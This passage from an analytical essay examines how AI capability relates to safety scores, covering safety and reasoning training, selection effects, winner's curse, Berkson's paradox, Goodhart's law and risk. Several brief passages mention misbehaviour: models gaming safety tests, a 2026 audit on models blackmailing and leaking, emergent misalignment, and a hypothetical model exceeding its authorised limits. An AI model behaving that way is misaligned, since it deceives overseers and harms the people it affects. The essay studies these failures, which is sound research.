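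Yuan and colleagues made the same comparison between two released models: o3, which had the old kind of safety training, and GPT-5, which had the new kind. GPT-5 was rated safe in 90% of cases and o3 in 85%. GPT-5 is also more capable, so the 5-point difference could come from capability, safety training or both. In the controlled pair, changing the safety training alone produced a 3-point difference. Subtracting 3 from 5 wouldn't isolate the effect of capability, because the underlying models differ, but the two results show how a change in safety training can look like an effect of capability.

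The paper doesn't report general capability tests for the controlled pair, so it doesn't prove they were equally capable. The sorting experiments by Howe's team provide more direct evidence. Training on attacks made the models much harder to fool, while their accuracy on ordinary examples usually stayed the same or improved. But this accuracy is a narrow measure of capability, and the tasks were much simpler than what people ask chatbots to do.

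Even the wording of the safety training examples can matter. In *Refuse without Refusal* (2026), models trained on explanations of why a request was harmful were similarly safe to models trained on explicit refusals, but refused fewer harmless requests. The pattern was the same in models from 2 billion to 72 billion parameters.

### The case that capability helps

Following a safety rule often takes skill. A model has to recognise a disguised request, understand the rule's purpose and work out how much it can safely say. In an example from Yuan's team, o3 fully answered a potentially dangerous technical question, but refused to give the same information when the wording sounded more suspicious. GPT-5 recognised the danger in the first version and offered safer help. A model that can't make such distinctions will either refuse too much or reveal too much.

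If this argument is right, the same safety training should work better on more capable models. Yuan and colleagues think their method is especially suited to stronger models. Clearly unsafe answers fell by 33% with the new training in the controlled pair, and by 50% from o3 to GPT-5. But o3 and GPT-5 differ in too many other ways for this to be a fair test. A better test would apply both kinds of safety training to a weaker and a stronger model and compare how much the new kind improves each.

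The experiments by Howe's team come closer to that design, and they support a limited version of the argument. Larger models needed fewer rounds of training and coped better with small changes in the attack. But their advantage over smaller models didn't grow with more training, and without training, being larger often didn't help. Capability seems to make some safety training more efficient, but more capable models still need that training.

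Comparisons between released models can confuse the effect of reasoning with that of a developer's safety training. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) tested 32 models and found that the three safest were all reasoning models, which it took as evidence that reasoning makes models safer. But two of the three came from OpenAI, so OpenAI's safety training may also explain the result. A better test is to have the same model answer with and without reasoning. In the honesty dilemmas described earlier, models chose the honest option more often when they reasoned first. This suggests that reasoning before answering helps, but it doesn't show that the training needed to produce a reasoning model is harmless.

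### The case that capability hurts

A more capable model can do more with a harmful request, and the training that makes it more capable can weaken earlier safety training. Huang's results are the best experimental evidence for this. All three reasoning models started from the same model, and their safety fell by 13 to 44 points. Differences between developers, or chance in a test of 1,000 questions, can't easily explain drops that large.

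The results don't imply that capable models must be unsafe. Training on immediate refusals brought safety back above its original level, but greatly reduced accuracy. Developers usually do safety training after reasoning training, with far more resources than the 1,000 examples in this experiment. The experiment shows the danger of skipping safety training or doing it badly.

Emergent misalignment is weaker evidence that greater capability makes models less safe. Schreiber and Goldstein's largest models were the most affected, but the damage came from fine-tuning on bad examples. In the experiments by Domingues and colleagues, general capability mostly stayed about the same, so safety can get worse without any gain in capability. Schreiber and Goldstein also found that models that behaved better at the start worsened more, but regression to the mean could explain part of that.

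The kind of change made to a model matters more for forecasting its safety than the size of the capability gain. Suppose a developer adds reasoning training to an existing model and its GPQA score rises by 18 points, as s1.1's did. The developer would predict a safer model from a panel in which capability and safety rise together, but s1.1's safety score fell by 44 points. The old model's safety result would also be a poor guide, so the developer would need to test the new version's safety.

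## The most capable model and the safest model: selection and extreme scores

People rarely pick a model at random. Buyers look at the top of a capability ranking, developers choose which versions to release, and the newest models often score higher than any in the panel. This selection can make capability and safety seem to conflict. In late 2025, for example, Gemini 3 Pro ranked first in capability on the Center for AI Safety's dashboard but ninth on risk. An imperfect correlation can produce such a gap even if more capable models tend to be safer.

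### Why one model seldom leads on both scores

In *Why the tails come apart* (2014), Gregory Lewis asked why the people who score highest on one measure so rarely score highest on another that is correlated with it. The tennis players with the fastest serves are very good but not the best, and the richest people are clever but not the cleverest. Sometimes the cause is a hidden trade-off, as when very tall basketball players might be less agile. Lewis thought such trade-offs were common but could not fully explain such a widespread pattern.

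Lewis's more general explanation is that very few people are extreme on any one measure. Suppose wealth depends equally on intelligence and conscientiousness, which are unrelated. He imagines ten people who are 4 SDs above average in intelligence and about 500 who are 3 SDs above. Both groups have average conscientiousness, so the first group is richer on average. But the most conscientious of the ten will typically be only about 1.5 SDs above average in conscientiousness, for a combined score of 5.5, while the most conscientious of the 500 will be about 3 SDs above, for a combined score of 6. The richest person therefore probably comes from the larger group, even though higher intelligence never reduces wealth in this example.

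A reader of the essay similarly estimated that the ten best basketball players among the 1,000 tallest young Americans would be about as good as the ten best among the next 100,000 by height. The first group is about 4 inches taller on average, but the second has 100 times as many people.

Lewis mistakenly wrote that when r² is 0.5, someone at +4 on one measure should be at about +2 on the other. The forecast should be +2.8, because r is then 0.71. A forecast of +2 would be correct if r itself were 0.5.

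The mistake comes from a geometric picture of correlation. If we write each measure as a list of everyone's distances from the average, and treat the two lists as arrows in a space with one dimension per person, the cosine of the angle between the arrows is r. Lewis took the cosine to be r². At an angle of 60 degrees, r is 0.5, so r² is only 0.25. In his wealth example, each factor accounts for half the variance, so people at +4 in intelligence average +2.8 in wealth.

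### The best of 20 models

Suppose 20 models come from a population in which capability and safety are both normally distributed and have a correlation of 0.5. On average, the most capable of the 20 will be 1.87 standard deviations above the mean in capability, so its predicted safety is 0.5 × 1.87, or 0.93 standard deviations above the mean. The safest of the 20 will average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean in safety. A buyer who chooses by capability therefore gets, on average, half the safety advantage of one who chooses by safety.

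The most capable model is also the safest only about one time in five. On average it ranks fifth or sixth in safety, and it has about a 15% chance of being less safe than the population average. The same figures apply to the capability of the safest model.

For an even chance that one model leads on both scores, the correlation would have to be about 0.78 with ten models, 0.85 with 20 and 0.91 with 100. If scores are normally distributed, no correlation below 1 is enough once the number of models is large. With n models, the chance that one leads on both eventually falls towards 1 in n, the same as if the scores were unrelated.

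Capability is still useful for choosing among many models. The most capable of 100 models averages +2.51, so its safety forecast is +1.25, which is higher than the forecast for the most capable of 20. As the pool grows, the most capable model's safety forecast rises, even though that model becomes less likely to be the safest. Finding that the most capable model isn't the safest is therefore very weak evidence that capability and safety are unrelated or that they conflict.

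### When extremes stay together

A May 2026 reply to Lewis's essay points out that a few people do reach the top of several fields. Arnold Schwarzenegger was a champion bodybuilder, a film star, a state governor and a property millionaire. If 100,000 places at the top of all fields combined went at random to the world's 8 billion people, the expected number of people with four places would be about 0.00000000001, yet the reply lists several, including Benjamin Franklin. This happens, according to the reply, because success in one field makes success in the next more likely. Bodybuilding made Schwarzenegger famous, fame brought him film roles, and his film career helped him enter politics.

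The calculation doesn't refute Lewis, because it assumes that success in different fields is unrelated, while he was writing about correlated measures. The reply's author also chose the examples after the fact and treats the calculation as a contrast, not an estimate. But the reply is right that the same individual sometimes ranks highest on both measures. Whether this happens depends on the joint distribution of the two scores (how often each combination of values occurs), not only on their correlation.

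One check is to take the top few per cent of cases on one score and see what share are also in the top few per cent on the other. The scores have tail dependence if this share does not approach zero as the top group shrinks. The table compares a joint normal distribution with a joint t distribution, which has a similar shape but more extreme values. Both have a correlation of 0.5, and the t distribution has four degrees of freedom, which control how heavy its tails are.

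| Top group on the first score | Share also in the top group on the second: normal | Share also in the top group on the second: t |
|---|---|---|
| Top 5% | 24% | 34% |
| Top 1% | 13% | 29% |
| Top 0.1% | 5% | 26% |
| Limit as the group shrinks | 0% | 25% |

In a joint t distribution, extreme scores tend to occur together because they come from shocks that enlarge both scores at once. Heavy tails alone don't produce this effect, since two independent heavy-tailed scores would reach their extremes separately. Shared shocks also occur in financial markets, where different sectors often move fairly independently in ordinary times but fall together in a crisis.

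The highest values on two scores also tend to occur together if one score has very heavy tails and the other equals it plus some ordinary noise, because a value many times larger than the rest stays the largest after a little noise is added. A reader of Lewis's essay simulated this and found that the highest value on the first score predicted the highest on the second very well.

For AI models, a shared shock might be a new training method that makes its developer's models both much more capable and much safer. Existing panels are too small to show whether this happens, since the top 5% of a 40-model panel is two models.

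### Why the best score is usually too high

Choosing the highest of several noisy scores partly selects for luck, so the winner's score usually overstates how good the winner is. This effect, called the winner's curse, is also why top scorers tend to score lower on a retest. It grows with the number of candidates.

Suppose several models are equally safe, and each has an 80% chance of passing any question on a 100-question safety test. The standard error of a score is 4 points. The higher of two models' scores will average about 82%, and the highest of 20 will average about 87%, although the models are equally safe. A developer who tests 20 versions of one model and publishes the best result will overstate the model's safety in the same way.

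The bias is smaller if the models really differ. With a reliability of 0.7, the safest-looking of 20 models will score 1.87 SDs above the mean on average, but would average 0.7 × 1.87, or 1.31, SDs above it on a retest. On a test with an SD of 10 points, the first score is too high by about 5.6 points on average.

Garrabrant (2017), in *Goodhart Taxonomy*, suggests choosing an option with one measure, then estimating how good it is with a second measure whose errors are independent of the first's. A safety forecast based on the top capability score doesn't need this correction, because the regression line already allows for errors in the capability scores. But the forecast will be wrong if the developer reports the new model's best score from several attempts while the panel's scores come from single attempts.

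### Negative correlations among released models

Most panels contain only models that developers decided to release. If developers weigh capability against safety in that decision, Berkson's paradox can make the correlation between the two negative among released models even when it is positive among all the models they build.

Suppose capability and safety have a correlation of 0.5 among all models, and developers release those with the highest sum of the two standard scores. The correlation among released models is about 0.04 if developers release the top half, −0.16 if they release the top quarter, and −0.33 if they release the top tenth. It falls because a moderately capable model must be very safe to make the cutoff, while a very capable one can make it with ordinary safety.

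We can work this out from the sum and the difference of the two standard scores, which are unrelated. Among all models, the sum has a variance of 2 × (1 + 0.5) = 3 and the difference has a variance of 2 × (1 − 0.5) = 1. Releasing only the top tenth cuts the variance of the sum to about 0.51 but doesn't change the variance of the difference. The covariance of capability and safety is a quarter of the gap between these variances, or (0.51 − 1)/4 = −0.12. Each score's own variance is a quarter of their total, or (0.51 + 1)/4 = 0.38. Dividing −0.12 by 0.38 gives a correlation of about −0.33.

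A reader of Lewis's essay gave an example from American college entrance tests. Mathematics and verbal scores are positively correlated across all students, but the correlation can be negative within one college, because each college tends to admit students with similar total scores.

The effect occurs only if developers let a high score on one measure make up for a low score on the other when they decide which models to release. If they set a separate minimum for each score, a positive correlation would weaken but not turn negative, and unrelated scores would stay unrelated. In the 2026 audit, capability had a correlation of −0.44 with avoiding blackmail and leaks. Selection might have contributed to this, but only if developers considered that kind of behaviour, or something related to it, when choosing which models to release.

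A buyer choosing among released models can still use a panel of released models to predict safety from capability, whatever produced the correlation, but a regulator who examines models before release can't safely do so. In the example above, a regulator who relied on the panel would expect more capable models to be less safe, when the opposite is true of the models the regulator sees.

### Goodhart's law and rare large errors

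Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure when people make it a target. Garrabrant distinguishes four ways this can happen. In regressional Goodhart, the measure equals the true goal plus noise, so choosing a high value also selects for noise, as in the winner's curse. If the goal and the noise are both normal with equal variance, a case that measures 4 has an expected goal value of 2 and expected noise of 2. He calls this the most benign kind because the option with the highest measured value is still the best choice.

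Garrabrant's causal Goodhart covers the problem in the previous section, where a developer raises capability in a way that doesn't improve safety. Adversarial Goodhart occurs when people exploit the measure, for example by training a model to do well on a safety test without making it safer in use. Extremal Goodhart concerns values outside the usual range.

Even regressional Goodhart can be serious if the errors have heavy tails. In an invented example, a developer runs a safety test on many versions of a model. The test is exactly right for 999 versions in 1,000, but for the other one a fault in the grading program adds 10 SDs to the score. True safety is normally distributed, and the fault is equally likely at every level of safety.

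| Minimum score for selection | Average true safety without the fault | Average true safety with the fault |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 2.4 | 2.3 |
| 3 | 3.3 | 1.9 |
| 4 | 4.2 | 0.1 |

The fault hardly matters when the minimum score is low. But only about 3 versions in 100,000 are truly 4 SDs above average, while 100 in 100,000 have the fault. Almost all versions that score at least 4 are therefore ordinary ones with the wrong score, so a developer who required such a score would end up with a version of about average safety.

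*When is Goodhart catastrophic?* (2023) gives a general result of this kind. Let V be the true value and X an error independent of V, so that the measured value is V + X, and select only the cases where V + X is above a threshold. If X has heavy tails and V has sufficiently lighter ones, the average of V among the selected cases falls back to its overall average as the threshold rises, because a huge measured value is much more likely to come from a huge error than from a huge true value. If X has lighter tails than an exponential distribution, as normal errors do, and V has no upper limit, the average of V among the selected cases keeps rising with the threshold.

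In the grading example the error can't exceed 10, so the theorem implies that selection will eventually work again. Even with the fault, a score of 13 would require a true safety of at least 3. But no developer would have enough versions to find one that scored 13, so the failure at 4 is what matters in practice.

The result relies on two assumptions that the essay calls very strong. The first is that selection works like picking cases above a threshold, whereas training changes a model in more complicated ways. The second is that the errors are independent of the true value. Independence guarantees that selecting for a high measured value won't give a worse average true value than choosing at random, but there is no such guarantee if the errors only average zero at every true value.

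*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which pushing the measure too far is useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm. The paper proves that the form depends on the tails of the discrepancy between the measure and the goal. The same issue arises when developers train chatbots on human ratings, because the training uses a learned estimate of what people would approve of, and that estimate always has some error. Developers often limit how far the model can move from its starting point, but *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that this precaution doesn't solve the problem if the errors have heavy tails.

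Picking the most capable model in the hope of getting a safe one means using capability as a measure of safety. If the part of capability unrelated to safety is roughly normally distributed, the most capable model is still the best choice based on capability alone. But if capability sometimes jumps for reasons unrelated to safety, such as a vastly larger training budget, the most capable model may rank first because of such a jump, and its capability is then little evidence of its safety.

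### Beyond the panel's range

A panel has no data above its most capable model, so a forecast for a stronger model has to assume the line continues. Garrabrant's extremal Goodhart covers cases where this assumption fails. For example, height helps in basketball, but Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8 feet 11 inches, needed leg braces to walk.

AI forecasts run into this quickly because the best capability score rises by nearly two SDs a year on the scale of the larger invented panel. If the best of 20 models scores +1.87, the best model a year later might score about +3.6. With a correlation of 0.5, the regression line gives a forecast safety score of +1.8 for that later model.

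An error in the slope matters more the further a model is from the panel's average. The standard error of the line at capability x, in standard scores, is roughly:

standard error of the line = residual spread × √((1 + x²) / number of models)

With 20 models and a residual spread of 0.87, the standard error of the fitted line is about 0.2 at average capability and 0.7 at a capability of +3.6. Combining the error at +3.6 with the residual spread gives a 95% range of about −0.4 to +4.0 for the new model's safety.

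That range still assumes a straight line. Suppose average safety instead follows a slight curve, 0.5x − 0.1(x² − 1), where x is capability. For the panel's best model, the curve gives a safety score of +0.7 and the line gives +0.9. The curve would explain only about 2 percentage points more of the variance within the panel, and it would take almost 300 models to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At a capability of +3.6, however, the curve gives +0.6 and the line gives +1.8. On the curve, safety falls as capability rises beyond +2.5, but hardly any model in the panel would have shown this decline.

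A buyer can reduce this problem by choosing a capable model that is still within the panel's range. Garrabrant similarly advises choosing a high value on the measure, but not one so high that the old relationship may no longer apply. A regulator can't avoid the newest models and has to test them directly.

One striking case wouldn't show whether safety rises or falls with capability. Suppose a developer shelves its most capable model because, in internal tests, it didn't reliably stay within its authorised limits. This could mean that safety falls at the highest levels of capability, but it could also be an ordinary residual or the result of some other change in training. Even if the straight line in the example were correct, a model at +3.6 would have about a 6% chance of being less safe than the panel's average, allowing for uncertainty in the slope.

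Shelving a model also shows only that it fell short of a standard, not where it would rank on a safety test that other models have taken. We are more likely to hear about a new model that fails its tests than one that passes, so a collection of such cases would be a biased sample.

### Safety scores and risk

A developer might hold a more capable model to a stricter standard because the same behaviour can do more harm. A safety score usually measures how often a model behaves badly in a test. Risk also depends on what happens when it does:

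expected harm = number of tasks × rate of harmful acts × average harm per act

Suppose an older model does something harmful in 1% of tasks and a newer one does so in 0.5%. The newer model has the better safety score. But if it is capable enough to cause three times as much harm per harmful act, its expected harm over the same number of tasks is 1.5 times the older model's. If it is also useful enough that people give it twice as many tasks, its expected harm is three times the older model's.

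Capability can be positively correlated with both safety scores and risk. If each additional standard deviation of capability halves the rate of harmful acts but triples the harm from each one, a model two standard deviations above average commits harmful acts a quarter as often as an average model, but each act does nine times as much harm. Its expected harm per task is therefore 2.25 times as high.

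Some safety tests partly allow for this. WMDP, which tests hazardous knowledge, measures something closer to the harm a model could do than to how it behaves. But averaging WMDP with a test of conduct wouldn't measure risk, because risk is the rate of harmful acts multiplied by the harm per act. A model poses little risk from its own conduct if it never acts on its dangerous knowledge, however much it has, or if it often tries to cause harm but can't succeed.

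The developer can also change the risk without changing the model. Restricting access to trusted customers reduces the number of dangerous requests, and requiring a person to approve important actions reduces the harm from each mistake. Neither would affect the model's score on a standard safety test.

A regulator who wants to forecast risk from capability would need to estimate how fast the harm per act grows with capability, as well as how the safety score changes. If harm per act grows quickly enough, the most capable model should be tested first, even when it has the best safety forecast.
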